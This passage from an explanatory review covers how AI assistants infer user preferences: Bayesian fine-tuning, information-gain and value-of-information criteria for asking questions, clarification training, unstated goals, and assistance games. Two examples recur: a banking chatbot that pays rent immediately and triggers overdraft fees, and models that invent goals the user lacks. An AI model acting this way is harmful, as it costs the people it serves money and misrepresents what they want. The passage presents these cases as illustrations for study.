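A model could match the Bayesian assistant's choices without keeping track of the user's preferences. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked for beliefs about those preferences inside Qiu and colleagues' Gemma models. The Bayesian-taught model made the same recommendation as the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers.

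The researchers trained simple decoders to read the probability of each preference from the models' internal activity, then calculated the best flight from those probabilities. For the Bayesian-taught model, this raised agreement only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already making nearly full use of the probabilities, and most of the remaining error came from the probabilities themselves. For the other model, the same step raised agreement from 69% to 78%, so that model had information about the user that it was not using.

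Decoding a belief doesn't prove that the model acts on it, so the researchers also inserted artificial beliefs and counted how often each model correctly changed or kept its recommendation. The Bayesian-taught model did so 77% of the time and the other model 52%, which is close to chance. The insertion worked only when it covered many words and several layers of the network, so the beliefs seem to be spread out, and the decoders may have missed part of them.

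### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for the user's choices. One way to compare questions is *expected information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty. For a question q with possible answers y, and with θ standing for what the user wants, it is

EIG(q) = H[p(y | q)] − average over θ of H[p(y | θ, q)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In bits, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible answer. The first term is how uncertain the answer is now, and the second is how uncertain it would be if the assistant knew what the user wanted. If the user would answer at random, the two terms are equal and the assistant learns nothing by asking. If what the user wants fully determines the answer, the second term is zero.

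The amount of information isn't the same as its usefulness. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compare questions by how much they improve the final decision:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) × V(beliefs after y) − V(beliefs now)

V is the expected benefit of the best action the assistant could take given those beliefs. The assistant asks the best question if that question's value outweighs the bother to the user, and otherwise acts.

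The two measures can give different results. In the example of the first assistant, four possible users are equally probable after the user picks A. One of them, who only wants a cheap flight, would pick D next, and the other three would pick E. If the assistant doesn't ask, it should book E, which will be right 75% of the time.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Expected information gain | Chance of booking the right flight afterwards | Value |
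|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you prefer cheaper flights? | 1/2 | 1 bit | 75% | 0 |
| Do you prefer longer flights? | 3/4 | 0.81 bits | 100% | 25 percentage points |

The question about price provides more information than the one about duration but is worthless for this decision. A "yes" leaves two possible users, one who wants D and one who wants E, so the assistant has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. A "no" leaves two users who both want E. Overall, the assistant is right 75% of the time, the same as without asking. The question about duration separates the user who wants D from the other three, so the assistant can always choose correctly. If the wrong flight would cost the user $200, that question is worth $50.

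Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking questions. However, the method relies on the language model's own probabilities and its predictions of how the user would answer. These estimates are probably the weakest part of the method, given how poorly the untrained models in the flight study judged users.

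### Training models to ask

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, extended Bayesian teaching to asking questions. Their teacher is a small program that updates its probabilities after each answer and asks whichever question has the highest expected information gain. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate it on three puzzles. In the puzzle closest to learning a person's wishes, a simulated user has hidden tastes in films, and the model may ask ten questions, each about which of two films the user prefers. It then recommends one of 40 other films.

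Before training, the model picked the user's favourite 3.2% of the time. A version trained only on the teacher's questions and final recommendations reached 8.5%. It asked fairly useful questions but could not turn the answers into a recommendation. A version that also learned to write down the teacher's beliefs at each step reached 34.5%, compared with 41% for the teacher. A model that copied a teacher asking random questions did much worse than one that copied a teacher asking informative questions, even when both wrote down their beliefs.

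The skill did not carry over to a new kind of puzzle. When the researchers trained a model on two of the puzzles and tested it on the third, it did about as well as the untrained model. Qiu and colleagues' models did transfer what they had learned, but their tasks (flights, hotels and shopping) all involved inferring tastes from choices. Li, Chang and Garcia's other two puzzles, about electronic circuits and secret words, have much less in common with the one about films.

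In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of a Bayesian teacher. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed one to 15 details, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was the share of missing details it recovered.

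When each assistant could ask one question per missing detail, the untrained one recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one 78.2%. Without questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so training had improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses. When the trained assistant could decide when to stop asking, it tended to stop too early.

The researchers then tested both assistants with 76 people, who tried to recreate a picture they could see. Participants could answer up to 15 questions and stop at any time. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.8 questions, compared with 4.9 for the untrained one, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. The generated image's similarity to the target improved about twice as much with the trained assistant, though both improvements were small. The trained assistant's questions were longer, and people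 using it read and wrote more words overall.

These results are encouraging because the assistant had trained only with simulated users and still helped real ones. But the participants had the target in front of them, whereas people often don't know what they want until they see the options, for example when planning a holiday. The training also counted every missing detail equally, so it could not teach the assistant which details a particular person cares about most.

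### Goals the user never mentioned

A request can seem complete but leave out part of what the person wants. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, describe someone who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot immediately takes the money from the person's current account and triggers overdraft fees. It did what the person asked, but the person also had a second goal and was wrong about how the chatbot would act.

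Sikes and Sreedharan turned this into a test using planning puzzles such as stacking blocks. A model received some of a person's goals, along with the plan the person expected a robot to follow. The plan contained clues to the remaining goals, but it rested on false beliefs about the starting situation, so some steps wouldn't work. The model had to list all the goals and add no others.

None of the models asked a question unless told to. This is weak evidence about everyday behaviour, because the instructions had asked directly for a list of goals. Telling the models to ask questions, with another language model answering as the person, had mixed results. Gemma 4 26B's success on the block puzzles rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen3.5 27B's success on puzzles about planetary rovers fell from 52% to 37%.

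One reason was that the models began to add goals the person didn't have. With the same instructions, Qwen added such goals in 11% of its answers before it asked questions and 36% afterwards. The simulated person also made mistakes and sometimes just listed the goals, so the test is weak evidence of how well the models would have understood a real person's answers. But it does show that asking questions can make a model's picture of the user less accurate.

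### Assistance games

An assistant that learns from choices, asks questions and acts has to decide when to do each. *Assistance games* treat this as a single problem. The game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is one of them. The human and the machine both try to maximise

E[ Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, human action, machine action; θ) ]

Here s_t is the situation at step t, γ makes later rewards count for less, and θ describes what the person wants. The machine starts with a prior over θ. Everything the person does, including correcting the machine, is evidence about θ. Asking a question is worthwhile if the answer will increase the total reward by more than the time spent asking reduces it, so the machine needs no separate rule for when to ask.

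The calculation is difficult because the machine must plan for every possible θ and predict how the person will respond. Earlier experiments had at most about 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. In it, a person builds a house in a Minecraft-like world, and the assistant helps without seeing the design. The method extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's action.

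In tests with a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of building actions the person needed from 200 to 158. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method built 7% at best. It had mostly learned to do nothing, because its early attempts to help were usually wrong. Real participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. For example, when someone removed a block from a wall that was too high, it removed the other excess blocks.

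The result shows that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals, but Laidlaw and colleagues stress that success depends heavily on predicting people accurately. Simulated people who built almost perfectly did not predict real people well, who were slower and less efficient. The researchers did better with a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions. Such recordings are easy to collect for a small building game, but would be much harder to collect for everything people ask of a general assistant. The researchers suggest applying the method to language models, with another language model playing the user, but have not tried it.

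### When confident updating does harm

One objection is that Bayes' rule will make a learner with wrong assumptions confident of something false. How serious this is depends on which assumption is wrong.

A mistaken prior often does limited damage if it gives the truth some probability. The second flight assistant recovered from its prior after one more choice. In one of Qiu and colleagues' checks, the Bayesian teacher used a prior opposite to the language model's own expectations, and the student still reached 66%, compared with 76% for the standard version. However, a network may fail to recover at all, as happened with the language model that Kumar, Eilender and Anderson had made suspicious of its users.

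A wrong likelihood is worse because more evidence can increase the error. The Bayesian flight assistant assumes that users never choose by mistake. If a user who only wants cheap flights clicks on E by accident, the probability of that kind of user falls to zero, and no later choice can raise it. Suppose the assistant assumes instead that people pick their favourite 90% of the time and each of the other two flights 5% of the time. Among the four possible users, the accidental click then lowers the cheap-only user's probability from 25% to about 2%, and two later choices that only this user would favour raise it to about 86%. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues found that when users picked the wrong flight between 10% and 60% of the time, Gemma taught by the Bayesian assistant did better than the assistant itself.

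Allowing for random mistakes doesn't help a learner with systematic ones. In *Human irrationality*, a simulated short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. A learner that expects only random mistakes concludes that the nearby reward is at least nearly as good as the better one. Across the study's tests, a wrong model of the person did much more harm than any bias the learner knew about. Hong and colleagues had a more hopeful result, that small errors in the model usually cause small errors in the inferred reward, but it applies only when the model is already roughly right.

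Designers can reduce the risk by estimating the prior from many people instead of guessing it. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system that learns which preferences tend to go together from other people's complete sets of preferences. One version sorts people into a fixed number of types and uses a new user's answers to work out which type fits, so one answer helps it predict many other preferences. Someone who fits none of the types may still get confident predictions based on whichever is closest.

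Asking before an expensive action is another protection, but it depends on the same beliefs. Suppose the banking chatbot assigns a 2% probability that the user wants to pay the rent by credit card at the end of the month, in which case paying from the current account would cost $500 in fees. A question that settles the matter is worth $10 (2% of $500), which is probably more than the bother of answering it. If the chatbot assigns a probability of zero instead, it calculates that asking is worth nothing and pays the rent immediately.
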